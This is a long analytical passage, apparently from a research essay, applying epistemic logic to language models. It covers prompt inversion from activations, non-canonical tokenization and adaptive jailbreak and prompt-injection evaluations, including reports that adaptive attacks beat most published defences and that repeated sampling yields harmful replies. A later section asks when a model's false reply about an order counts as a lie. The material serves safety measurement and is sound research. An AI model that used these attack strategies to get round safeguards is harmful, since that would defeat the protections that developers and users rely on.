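Allowing all token sequences determines which contexts can occur, but not which states of the world can occur with each context. The choice of those states doesn't affect what the model knows about its own context, but it determines what the model knows about the order.

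### From prompts to activations

If the local state is the context, the model trivially knows every fact that the context determines. If the local state is the model's activations, what the model knows depends on whether two contexts can produce the same activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in an idealised setting, every sequence that fits in the context window has a different last-token state with probability 1. The last-token state is the list of numbers that a transformer computes at the final token and uses to predict the next one. The theorem assumes that a developer draws the initial weights at random from a continuous distribution, then trains the network with a finite number of gradient-descent steps, which adjust the weights to reduce the error on the training data.

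In a toy model with a single weight w, two prompts might lead to the states w² and w. These states are equal only when w is 0 or 1, and a weight drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being either.

The general proof relies on real-analytic functions, which equal a power series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic because the network consists of operations such as sums, products and exponentials. To show that it isn't zero everywhere, they need one setting of the weights that gives the prompts different states. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, they choose weights that make the state depend only on the last token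 and its position. Otherwise, they choose weights that make the network copy the first differing token to the last position. The set of weights that give these two prompts the same state therefore has no volume. Since the number of pairs of prompts is finite, the set of weights that do this for at least one pair has no volume either.

After any finite number of training steps, the probability that the weights lie on this set is still zero, and so is the probability of a collision. A gradient-descent step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training error and η is a step size between 0 and 1. Nikolaou and colleagues show that, except on a set with no volume, this map is locally invertible, so it can stretch or bend a region of weights but not flatten it.

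The argument can fail if the network uses a function with a flat stretch. If two prompts led to the states max(0, w) and max(0, 2w), the states would collide at 0 for every negative w. Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 models, including GPT-2, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the functions in all of them are real-analytic. A designer can also cause collisions on purpose by giving two tokens the same embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token at the network's input. Swapping one token for the other then never changes the state.

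Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the analysis to each layer of the network and points out that its proof that training preserves distinct states does not cover two common practices, clipping large gradients and storing weights at low precision.

### Tests and the limits of precision

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six trained models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts taken from web pages, Wikipedia, code and other text. None of the about 5 billion pairs was closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.62. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. For Gemma3-1B, they compared more than 343 billion pairs and again found no collision.

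These tests cover a tiny part of the space, and mostly ordinary text. Across the whole space, limited numerical precision can force different sequences to share a last-token state. In the smallest GPT-2, this state has 768 numbers. At 16 bits each, they can take at most 2^12,288, or about 10^3,699, different values. That is fewer than the 10^4,814 possible sequences, so some sequences must share a state. At 32 bits, GPT-2 has enough possible states, but Llama-3.1-8B does not. Its state has 4,096 numbers, which allow about 10^39,457 different values, while its window of 131,072 tokens allows more than 10^669,000 sequences. This argument does not apply to the theorem, which treats weights and activations as real numbers with unlimited precision.

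*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) identifies sequences that come close to colliding, which the count alone can't do. It compares a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more, and proves that, if information about position fades with distance, the two last-token states get arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. In Gemma 7B, the states for a string of ones and the same string with an extra one were almost indistinguishable at machine precision after about 50 digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the states apart in a similar copying task. Such near-collisions are compatible with the theorem, which guarantees that the distance is above zero but gives no minimum.

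Rounding can also give different prompts the same state. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits and found no collisions. Von Strauss instead rounded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after computing them. At 8 bits no two prompts in the sample collided, but at 4 bits 1,713 pairs did.

The counting argument applies only to the last-token state. If the local state includes the activations at every position, the network's input layer reveals the sequence, provided that all tokens have distinct embeddings after rounding. The theorem is therefore needed to determine what a model knows about its context only if the analyst restricts the local state to the last token.

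### Recovering the text

Nikolaou and colleagues turned their result into a program, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from one layer's activations at all positions. It works from left to right and, given the tokens recovered so far, tries candidates for the next one until the network produces the observed activations. In the worst case it tries the whole vocabulary at each position. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 without error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last-token state alone.

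*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) uses a different search on GPT-2. For each position, the search adjusts a list of numbers until the network's output matches the observed activations, then looks for a real token nearby. It exactly recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts from web pages when it checked up to 2,000 nearby tokens, and 97.5% when it checked up to 10,000 and ran for longer. Most failures involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. In a direct comparison, SIPIT was at least 27 times as fast and recovered every prompt, so the failures were due to the search method, not missing information.

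### Knowing everything about the prompt

Suppose the local state is the model's exact activations, and no two contexts produce the same activations. Then any two points with the same activations have the same context, so the model knows every fact that the context determines. For example, if a user pastes in 1,000 ones, the model knows that there are 1,000. It would know the same things about its context if the context itself were the local state.

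The model's behavior may reveal little of this knowledge. Nikolaou and colleagues put 10,000 different passages before the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox and a lazy dog. The models predicted "dog" every time, although their states still differed between passages. Under the clause for K, a model in this test knows which passage it has read, but its predicted next word doesn't reveal which one.

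In other cases the model gets the answer wrong. Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero. When the string reached about 300 digits, it started to answer "one". When they asked it to add up or count the ones in long strings, its most common answer was 100, whatever the length. We need something like algorithmic knowledge to describe what a model can work out.

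An analyst could try to stay closer to what the model can use by rounding the activations before comparing them. Two contexts with the same rounded activations would then be treated as indistinguishable, and the model would not count as knowing any fact that separates them. But the result would depend on the number of bits kept, and a difference that survives rounding may still have no effect on the reply.

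Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that the activations still contain the information about the input when a method fails to read it from them. In the idealised setting, this is right for facts about the input, but it doesn't extend to facts about the world, because with fixed weights the context determines the activations.

### Knowing nothing about the world

The analyst now has to decide which states of the world can occur with each context. An analyst who wants to assume nothing about users or tools will allow every combination. In that case:

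> The model knows a fact about the world only if the fact holds in every run.

To prove this, let φ be a fact whose truth depends only on the state of the world, and suppose φ is false in some state w. Let c be the model's present context. Since R contains every combination of world state and context, it contains a run in which the world is in state w and the model has context c. The model has the same local state in that run, but φ is false, so the model does not know φ. The same proof works if the local state is the activations. The model therefore knows only those facts about the world that are true in every run, such as the capital of France in a run space where it is always Paris.

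In the table of 1,000 runs, the model knew at N that the order had not shipped. If every combination is possible, it no longer knows this, because R also contains runs in which the context contains N and the order has shipped. Adding more text does not help, because even if the context contains the tool's result, a courier's receipt and a message from the warehouse manager, R also contains a run with the same text in which the order has not shipped.

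The model loses its knowledge of the world because context and world are independent, not merely because R contains every sequence. Suppose R contains every sequence, but contexts in which the tool's result is N occur only when the order has not shipped. The model then still knows at N that the order has not shipped.

Probabilities give a similar result. If the order has shipped with probability 0.6 and the context is independent of this, then

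> P(shipped | c) = P(shipped) = 0.6

for every context c with positive probability. The model knows to degree 0.6 that the order has shipped, whatever it reads, as it did when a forger controlled the tool.

If training is part of the run and the weights are part of the local state, the proof applies only to knowledge gained from the context. The model may still know the town clerk's birthday from its weights, but it cannot learn a new birthday from a prompt.

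### Sequences that cannot arise

Many sequences in this run space cannot reach the model through an ordinary chat window. Software called a tokenizer turns what a user types into tokens, and most tokenizers always split the same text in the same way. Other splits are called non-canonical. If the vocabulary contains the tokens "c", "a", "t", "at" and "cat", the word "cat" has three possible splits, but the tokenizer produces only one. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text.

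*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) draws a split at random by building a graph in which each path is one split and weighting each step by the number of ways to complete the split after it. For "cat", two splits begin with "c" and one begins with "cat", so the method starts with "c" two-thirds of the time, and each of the three splits has probability 1/3.

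Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, measured how well three models cope with such input on 20 benchmarks. They split the same questions either at random, more finely than usual, or into single characters, and calculated how much of its usual score each model kept on average:

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
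| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

An unusual split can also improve accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits of ten-digit numbers in threes from the right instead of the left, Llama's accuracy at addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

These three models had gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on pairs of requests and responses. Models without it often produced nonsense when the text was split into single characters. Zheng and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model treat the strange splits as spelling mistakes, but models without instruction tuning then imitate them. A developer who tests a model only on typed text therefore has limited evidence about how it will behave with other splits of the same text.

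Whether R needs non-canonical splits depends on the software. A program that sends token numbers directly to the model can use any split. The model can also produce a non-canonical split, because the sampler picks one token at a time and might pick "c" and then "at". This seems to be uncommon, since *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) reports that the canonical split usually has nearly all of a text's probability. If the software stores the reply as text and splits it again for the next turn, the non-canonical split disappears. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) introduces methods that give every non-canonical split probability zero. These methods remove no text from the possible replies, but according to the paper's impact statement, they might make a model less robust to rare or adversarial inputs.

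Reserved control tokens matter more in the order example. Chat models use them to mark where each turn begins and whether it comes from the user, the model or a tool. A service can treat a typed copy of such a marker as ordinary text, so that only its own software can insert the real token. The analyst may then leave out runs in which a customer forges a tool result. N in the customer's message still gives the model no information about the order, but N in a tool's turn shows that the tool returned it. If the tool returns N only for unshipped orders, N in its turn again guarantees that the order has not shipped.

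Some interfaces also let a developer write a turn in the model's name, so the context can contain a reply that the sampling rule would never generate. With top-p at 0.95, for example, the shop's model never generates "not shipped" after S. If R allows inserted turns and this reply appears in an earlier model turn, the model can infer that somebody inserted it. The reply "shipped" could have been generated or inserted, and the model cannot determine which.

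At temperature 1 without truncation, the model could have produced either reply, so finding "not shipped" is evidence of insertion but not proof. The model writes that reply with probability 0.03, so it is about 33 times as likely to appear if a developer always inserts it. In a run space without inserted turns, all of the model's earlier replies came from its sampler.

### Guarantees for every sequence

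A property that holds for every sequence holds whatever users write, even if their habits change. Du and colleagues' proof that a transformer's replies end with probability 1 is a guarantee of this kind. The shop could add another such guarantee by having a program block any confirmation unless the tool has returned S. This rule would hold for all 10^4,814 sequences, because the check doesn't depend on how the network responds. It would not guarantee that the order has shipped, since the tool can be wrong.

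Guarantees over all token sequences have to come from a proof about the network or the software around it, because nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the sequences. Sampling them uniformly would not help either, because the measured failure rate would describe how the model handles gibberish. If the shop's instructions take up 100 tokens, the probability that a random GPT-2 sequence of at least that length begins with them is about 10^−470.

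A claim about every sequence can also be false because of a sequence that nobody will ever send. An analyst who finds a counterexample therefore has to check whether it can arise before concluding that a product is unsafe.

A guarantee that makes no assumptions about users or tools cannot show that the model knows an order has not shipped. To show this, the analyst needs a good reason to exclude the runs in which the tool's answer is false.

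## Adversarial prompts

An analyst who can't predict what users will write, but doesn't want to allow every token sequence, can specify what prompt writers are able to do. These writers, some of whom may want the model to fail, are part of the first adversary.

### Writers as functions

Halpern and Tuttle treat a scheduler, which decides which processor acts next, as an adversary whose decisions can depend on what has happened so far. We can define a prompt writer in the same way, as a function w from everything the writer has seen to the next message:

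> next message = w(o₁, o₂, …, o_t),

where o₁ to o_t are the writer's observations up to that point. Each w gives one computation tree.

*Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* (Goren, Moses and Spiegelman, 2020) uses this construction for networks in which an adversary decides when messages arrive and how faulty participants behave. It calls the probabilistic structure under one adversary strategy an ensemble. There is no distribution over strategies, so the paper's probabilistic claims begin "for every ensemble". The corresponding claim about a language model begins "for every prompt writer in the class W", and its strength depends on which prompt writers W contains.

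W doesn't need to include writers who make random choices. Such a writer's chance of success is an average of the chances of writers who don't, so it cannot exceed the highest of those chances.

### Which text the writer controls

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the developer's rules. In a prompt injection, someone else places text where the model will read it, to turn the system against its user. In the shop, a customer could attempt a jailbreak, and a seller could attempt an injection in a note that the tool returns along with S or N.

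| Text the writer controls | Degree to which the model knows at S that the order has shipped |
|---|---|
| the customer's messages | 600/601 |
| the seller's note | 600/601 |
| the tool's result | 0.6 |

The last row is the forger's tree described earlier. The other rows assume that the writer cannot insert control tokens and does not know whether the order has shipped. A seller who did know could attach a particular note only to unshipped orders, which would reduce the degree to 0, as happened with the customer who had phoned the warehouse.

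A customer may therefore change the model's reply without changing what the context indicates about the order. If an adversarial message makes the model answer "not shipped" after S, the context still supports "shipped" to degree 600/601. Most work on adversarial prompts concerns the model's replies, so from here on the fact we consider is about a reply.

### Reacting to the model's replies

Suppose the shop forbids its assistant to promise refunds. A customer who wants one sends an opening message, and the model's reply is friendly or formal with probability 1/2 each. The customer then sends either message A or message B. The probability that the model promises a refund depends on both the message and the tone of its own earlier reply:

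| Customer's next message | After a friendly reply | After a formal reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.06 |

A writer who fixes both messages in advance gets a promise of a refund with probability ½ × 0.06 = 0.03, whichever message comes second. A writer who reads the reply can send A after a friendly one and B after a formal one, which raises the probability to 0.06. If W contains only fixed writers, the model knows to degree 0.97, before the conversation starts, that it will not promise a refund, and this degree drops to 0.94 if W also contains writers who react. Allowing reactions adds two trees to the two for fixed writers, so the minimum probability of no promise can fall but not rise.

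The two kinds of writer produce the same contexts. In the context with a friendly reply followed by A, the probability of a promise is 0.06 whichever writer sent the messages. But a fixed writer reaches a vulnerable context half the time, while a reacting writer always does. A tester who measures the failure rate in a set of recorded contexts therefore learns nothing about how often a determined customer can steer the conversation into a vulnerable one.

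### Knowing the weights

If the weights are the same in every run, a writer who knows them can't lower the minimum. W contains every function from observations to messages, so it already includes those that send the most damaging message. A writer who finds that message by studying the weights is the same function as one who sends it by luck.

Secrecy lowers a writer's chances in this framework only if the secret varies between runs. Suppose the shop picks one of ten versions of its model at random for each conversation, and each version has its own message that always extracts a refund and never works on the other versions. A writer who can send only one message succeeds with probability 1 if they know the version and 0.1 if they don't.

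In practice, access to the weights makes damaging messages easier to find. Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access. At the highest, the attacker can inspect the weights and all internal computations. At the middle level, the attacker can send prompts and receive the model's probabilities or scores. At the lowest, the attacker can send prompts but receives only the final output. To account for the difficulty of finding a damaging message, an analyst has to limit the attacker's queries and computing time. The limit must cover the search for a message as well as the conversation, since a program that already contains the message can send it with almost no computation.

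### Foreseeing the random numbers

The sampler's random numbers vary between runs, so adding a writer who knows them in advance to W makes a difference. Suppose A and B each have 50 wordings. Each wording has the same probability of success as before but changes the token probabilities slightly, so the same random numbers can produce a promise with one wording and a refusal with another. If the wordings succeed independently, the probability that at least one suitable wording works is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 0.955. A writer who knows the random numbers can find a wording that works and send only that one. The probability that the model will not promise a refund then falls from 0.94 to about 0.045.

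Rabin's primality test has the same weakness. Its guarantee holds only if whoever chose the number did so without knowing the random draws. Someone who knew the draws could look for a composite number that passes every round.

Computer scientists have studied how much randomness helps against adversaries of different strengths. An on-line algorithm must handle each request before seeing the next, and its competitive ratio compares its performance with the best possible in hindsight. An "oblivious" adversary chooses all the requests in advance, while an adaptive one chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier choices. *On the power of randomization in on-line algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) proved that randomness is of very limited use against adaptive adversaries. If a randomized algorithm achieves some competitive ratio against the strongest adversary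 in the paper, a deterministic algorithm achieves the same ratio.

If a model has some chance of resisting a writer who knows the random numbers, there is at least one seed with which no message in the class works. The operator could use that seed in every conversation and have a deterministic model that never fails against these messages. So random sampling can't protect against this writer unless some deterministic version of the model never fails. With a large class of messages, a seed like this is unlikely to exist, and without one, any guarantee that the model has a nonzero chance of resisting is false.

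Most services can reasonably exclude this writer, as long as callers can neither choose nor predict the seed.

### Every writer, or no writer

The example with 50 wordings satisfies one of these two claims at p = 0.06 and badly violates the other:

> For every writer w in W, the probability that w succeeds is at most p.
>
> The probability that some writer in W would succeed is at most p.

Here W contains the writers who react to the reply but don't know the random numbers. Each succeeds with probability at most 0.06, but for about 95.5% of the possible random numbers, at least one of them would succeed. The probability in the lower claim equals the success rate of a writer who can foresee the random numbers and imitate whichever member of W will succeed.

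The lower claim implies the upper one, but the upper claim gives only a weaker bound in the other direction. If W has M members, the probability that at least one would succeed is at most Mp. With ten writers and p = 0.03, that bound is 0.3. With a million writers, each one's chance would have to be below one in a hundred million to guarantee a total below 1%. Knowledge to degree α corresponds to the upper claim, because it takes the minimum over separate trees. The upper claim is appropriate for one customer who cannot see the seed.

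When testers try several variants of an attack, it also matters whether they pick the best variant overall or the best one for each request. Suppose two variants each succeed on a different 50 of 100 forbidden requests. Each variant has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who picks the right one for each request succeeds on all 100. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that in both families of attack it examined, the best configuration missed requests on which others succeeded. A developer who protects a model only against the highest-scoring configuration could leave it vulnerable on those requests.

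### A hundred attempts

A customer who fails can usually start a new conversation. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.03 and the sampler's draws are independent, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is

> 1 − (1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

"The model fails with probability 0.03" is therefore incomplete until the analyst says whether that is per reply, per conversation or per customer. To keep the probability of any failure at 0.03 for a customer who makes 100 attempts, the shop needs a failure rate of about 0.0003 per attempt.

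Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that a published comparison of two attack methods on a Llama 2 model measured success differently for each. The reported success rates were 0.89 and 0.31. For the first method, the testers drew 392 replies to each request and in effect counted a success if any of them was harmful, while for the second they drew only one reply. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time on a single try has a 0.98 probability of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so these figures could not show which method was better.

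Repeatedly sampling replies to an unaltered request may work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at temperature 2, and got at least one reply judged harmful for 83% of them. An earlier study had reported 88% on the same requests and model for the best of 17 attack methods. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough. Many of the requests also didn't ask for anything a provider would clearly forbid, so both rates are poor measures of danger.

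The average success rate for single attempts does not determine the success rate for repeated attempts. Suppose 20% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. The average is 20%, and 20% of requests succeed at least once in 50 attempts. If every request has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, the average is the same, but each request will almost certainly succeed at least once in 50 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the sampling settings, the average stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

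Repetition multiplies the judge's mistakes too, just as taking the highest score over many tokens multiplied a detector's false alarms.

### From fixed tests to adaptive ones

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had used fixed collections of known attack prompts, or general search methods with little computing, and had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, using feedback from earlier attempts and a large amount of computing. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

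A model trained to resist injections had allowed 2% of attacks in a fixed test but allowed 96% in an adaptive one. The detector PIGuard did better than most defences, but the attack still succeeded 71% of the time. Secrecy helped another defence, which relied on a hidden check, but not enough to make it safe. The attack got past it 76% of the time with no information about the check and 95% of the time with a full description.

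A fixed collection of prompts is a small W whose members don't depend on the model's replies. The designers of a defence also know these prompts, or similar ones, before they finish it. Such a test can show that a defence exists for these attacks, but users of a product need a defence that comes first and holds against attacks people design afterwards.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of the tasks, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on every task. A task counted as a human success if any participant succeeded. The result shows that people found attacks the automated search missed, but not that a typical participant would do better than the search.

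These experiments show that damaging writers exist, but they don't measure how often customers would find such attacks. They also can't rank the defences, because the tests differed from one defence to another. In the terms used here, a successful attack puts an upper limit on the degree to which the model knows that it will behave, but an unsuccessful search doesn't establish a lower limit, because W may contain a better writer. Nasr and colleagues say that resisting their methods is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A lower limit needs a proof, such as the one for a program that blocks every confirmation unless the tool has returned S.

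### Harmful reachability

Tests usually record whether the replies a model happened to give were harmful. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, estimate the probability of a harmful reply from the computation tree. For a prompt x, let H(x) be the total probability of the harmful continuations. If an attacker has tried the original request x₀ and q further prompts, the attacker's score is

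> max { H(x₀), H(x₁), …, H(x_q) }.

H(x) accounts for the randomness in sampling from a single prompt x, and the maximum accounts for the choice among the prompts tried so far. As the attacker tries more prompts, the score can rise but not fall.

The whole tree is too large to search, so Kapoor and colleagues use the pruning rule from LLMChecker. They tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, all four refused every request. The scores were nevertheless very different:

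| Model | Original requests | Highest over 18 fixed rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.002 | 0.144 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.004 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.004 | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.211 | 0.782 |

Mistral was by far the worst of the four models when W contained only the original requests, but both Qwen models were worse than Mistral when W also included the rewordings. A safety ranking can therefore depend on the class of writers, even when the models and forbidden topics stay the same.

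The scores are approximate. The trees are eight tokens deep with at most two branches at each step, and another language model judges whether each short continuation is harmful. Discarding branches makes the score too low, and judging only the opening can make it too high, because a reply that starts out looking compliant may turn out to be harmless. To check the scores, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 replies for each of 540 combinations of request and rewording and had a different model judge them. The rank correlation between the scores and the measured rates of harm was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model. The scores are good enough for choosing which prompts to test further, but not reliable as probabilities of harm.

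### How capable a writer to assume

There is a strong case for assuming the worst possible input when someone can choose the input and gains from a failure. Such a person isn't limited to the prompts in past conversations. People also share the prompts they find, so one that no customer sent last month may be common next month. Nasr and colleagues note that real attacks will always differ from those in a fixed test, and that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break.

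The objection is that the worst case is usually very unlike anything that will happen. If W includes writers with unlimited attempts and advance knowledge of the random numbers, almost every model gets a degree near 0, so the analysis cannot help anyone choose between models. A customer who wants a ten-dollar refund is unlikely to use days of computing to get it. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* describes the attacker's best case as one valid threat model among others, and Nasr and colleagues say that the detectors they defeated can still help stop unsophisticated attackers.

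Defenders of worst-case analysis can reply that it doesn't require an all-powerful adversary. Cryptographers make claims about every attacker within stated limits on computation, and an analyst can limit W in the same way. The disagreement is then about where to set the limits. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day. That standard seems right for a system that guards dangerous information, where a single successful attack may cause great harm. It seems too strict for the shop, which can absorb a few undeserved refunds. But the shop should not rely heavily on working prompts being hard to find, because once one customer finds one, others can use it without repeating the search.

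The shop would give more information by reporting the degree for several attempt budgets. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.03, the model knows to degree 0.97 that a customer with one attempt will get no refund. The degree falls to 0.74 for a customer with ten attempts and to 0.05 for one with 100.

The shop could also combine this with an estimate of how many customers are hostile. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is hostile and makes 100 attempts, while each of the others has one ordinary conversation in which the model never wrongly promises a refund. Then about 9% of all conversations are attacks, and the model wrongly promises a refund in about 0.3% of conversations, but 95% of the hostile customers get at least one such promise. If the shop limits each customer to five attempts, that figure falls to about 14%, as long as customers can't get around the limit by opening new accounts.

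## A claim of lying judged under different run spaces

Suppose the shop's tool returns S, the order has shipped, and the model tells the customer "not shipped". The statement is false, but it could be a lie or a mistake. We will call it a lie if the model knew, just before it began its reply, that the order had shipped. (Most definitions also require intent, as *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) does, though *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) deliberately leaves it out.)

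The event is the same in every row of this table. Only the specification changes.

| Specification | Does the model know at S that the order has shipped? | Was it a lie? |
|---|---|---|
| the tool never errs | yes | yes |
| the tool errs in one run in 1,000 | no | no |
| the same, but a degree of 0.99 is enough | yes, to degree 600/601 | yes |
| a forger may control the tool, and 0.99 is enough | no, only to degree 0.6 | no |
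| the order has shipped in every run | yes, trivially | yes |
| every token sequence can occur in every state of the world | no | no |

The top two verdicts differ because of a single run. The threshold of 0.99 restores the verdict of "lie", but a threshold of 0.999 would not, because 600/601 is about 0.998.

Using a threshold also has the odd consequence that a true statement can count as a lie. In the error run, the order has not shipped, so a model that reads S and replies "not shipped" gives a true reply. But the model knows to degree 600/601 that the order has shipped, so the reply would count as a lie. This cannot happen with K, since a model can know only what is true. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) accepts a similar consequence. It studies "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that a model believes to be false, and notes that such a statement can turn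 out to be true.

In the bottom two rows, the tool's answer doesn't affect whether the model is lying. If the order has shipped in every run, a model that repeats a mistaken N from the tool is lying. If every text can occur in every state of the world, a model could deny every shipment, whatever it reads, without lying.

### Adding runs to a claim of honesty

Adding runs can change this one event from a lie to a mistake but not the reverse, because extra runs can remove the model's knowledge but cannot create it. The general claim "the model never lies about the order" must hold at every point in R, so new runs also add points where the model might lie.

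Suppose the model sometimes says "not shipped" after reading S, and its reply probabilities do not depend on which runs the analyst includes.

| Runs in R | What the model knows | "The model never lies about the order" |
|---|---|---|
| the 600 runs with S and a shipped order | at S, that the order has shipped | false |
| those and the error run | at S, not whether the order has shipped | true |
| those and some runs where a courier's receipt follows S | after the receipt, that the order has shipped | false |

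Here a receipt arrives only for shipped orders, and the model sometimes denies shipment even after reading one.

Changing R can make the claim true or false because R determines both what the model knows and where the claim must hold. An analyst can separate these two roles by choosing a set T of points in R at which to check the claim. Adding points to T can then only change the claim from true to false, and adding runs to R while T stays fixed can only change it from false to true.

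Assuming more tool faults or more powerful forgers is cautious when the claim is that a model knows something, but lenient when the claim is that it never lies, because a model that knows less has fewer opportunities to lie. A demanding test for certifying a model as honest would therefore combine the smallest reasonable R with a large T.

### Can a modeller obtain any verdict?

The table of verdicts supports a serious objection to judging lies this way, namely that whoever chooses R can obtain any verdict. If the model's local state does not settle a true fact, the analyst can choose whether the model counts as knowing it by including or leaving out runs, as with the error run.

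Even with probabilities, the analyst keeps much of this freedom. If the analyst assumes that 15% of orders have shipped instead of 60%, the degree at S with an honest tool falls to about 0.986, which is below the threshold. A developer who wants to clear its model of lying, or a critic who wants to show that it lied, could choose assumptions that give that result.

This freedom has limits. If the order had not shipped, then under any R that contains the actual run, the model would not know that it had. The model knows any fact that its context settles, whatever R contains. Suppose it tells the customer, "The tracking result I received was 'not shipped'." Its context contains S, so this is a lie under all six specifications. The choice of R matters for statements about the world outside the context, which are usually what customers care about.

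### Limiting the choice

Analysts could fix the specification before they see the transcript, as Williams and colleagues did with their forecasts. This would stop them from adding a forger to excuse something the model had already said. But a developer who already knows that its model often denies shipments could write the forger in from the start. Analysts may also fail to foresee an event, such as the tool returning an empty message, and if no run in R allows for it, someone has to extend R afterwards.

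The purpose of the claim can also guide the choice. Here we want to judge what the model did with the tool's answer, so we can reject the two specifications under which that answer makes no difference. The purpose also helps us decide how to treat the error run. Researchers who invent a conversation can stipulate that the tool was right and leave the error run out. A shop investigating a real complaint cannot, so it should use its measured error rate with a threshold. But the purpose may not settle whether the threshold should be 0.99 or 0.999, and the shop and the customer may have different purposes.

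Finally, analysts can report whether the verdict survives changes in the specification. Counting the rows of a table would be a poor way to do this, since anyone can add rows. It is more informative to find where the verdict changes. Suppose forgers control the tool for a share f of orders, regardless of whether those orders have shipped. Then

> P(shipped | S) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.001(1 − f) + 0.4f),

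which is at least 0.99 if f is at most about 1.27%. In the earlier example, the shop's audits showed only that f is at most 5%, so the shop cannot yet say whether the model lied. If a better audit lowered that limit to 1%, the verdict would be "lie" for every value of f that the audit allows.

Reporting this boundary seems the best answer to the objection, because readers who reject the analyst's estimate of f can use their own. Analysts still need to choose a range of run spaces that suits the purpose of the claim, and preferably publish it before they look at any transcripts. If they had to consider every possible run space, an accusation of lying could be upheld only if it concerned facts that the context settles.

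### Writing the runs down for a model checker

An epistemic model checker is a program that takes a description of a system and determines whether a statement about agents' knowledge holds in it. Someone must specify the runs before the checker can start. In *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, Huang and van der Meyden (2013) say the description must give a finite set of states, which of them can come first, which can follow which, what each agent observes in each state, and which facts are true there.

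The user also decides how much the agents remember. An agent's local state can be its current observation, that observation and the time, or everything it has observed so far. The model checker MCK supports all three.

A description of the shop could have variables for whether the order has shipped, whether the tool is faulty, what the tool returns and what the model replies. If the condition on initial states includes "the tool is not faulty", the model knows at S that the order has shipped, but it no longer knows this if the analyst deletes that clause. If the order must have shipped in every initial state, the model knows it trivially. Each assumption is a line in the program that a critic can find and dispute, though the program cannot determine whether it is justified.

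Al-Bataineh (2017), in *Epistemic Model Checking of Atomic Commitment Protocols with Byzantine faults*, used MCK to study when a participant in a database transaction can know that the coordinator is cheating, which is close to our question. The participants vote on whether to complete the transaction, and the coordinator should announce "commit" only if everyone votes yes. In this model, messages always arrive, and the coordinator can cheat by announcing the wrong decision or by telling participants different things. A participant who votes no and hears "commit" therefore knows that the coordinator is cheating, but one who votes yes and hears "abort" may not, because somebody else may have voted no. If R also contained runs in which messages changed in transit, the participant who voted no would not know either.

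Model checkers can find knowledge that people have overlooked, but only in small systems. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden, 2025) studies agents that must agree on a value even though some may crash. In one textbook protocol, the agents share every value they have seen and decide after a fixed number of rounds. The model checker MCK showed that with three agents and up to two crashes, the agents know enough to decide a round earlier. With six agents, the check took 73 seconds if at most one could crash, but did not finish within ten minutes if two could.

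Alpturer and colleagues say that their technique usually works with up to 100 to 200 yes-or-no variables. Encoding one GPT-2 token takes 16 of them, so encoding the context directly would reach this limit after 6 to 12 tokens. An analyst therefore has to replace the text with a few relevant facts, such as whether it contains S, and justify that simplification too.

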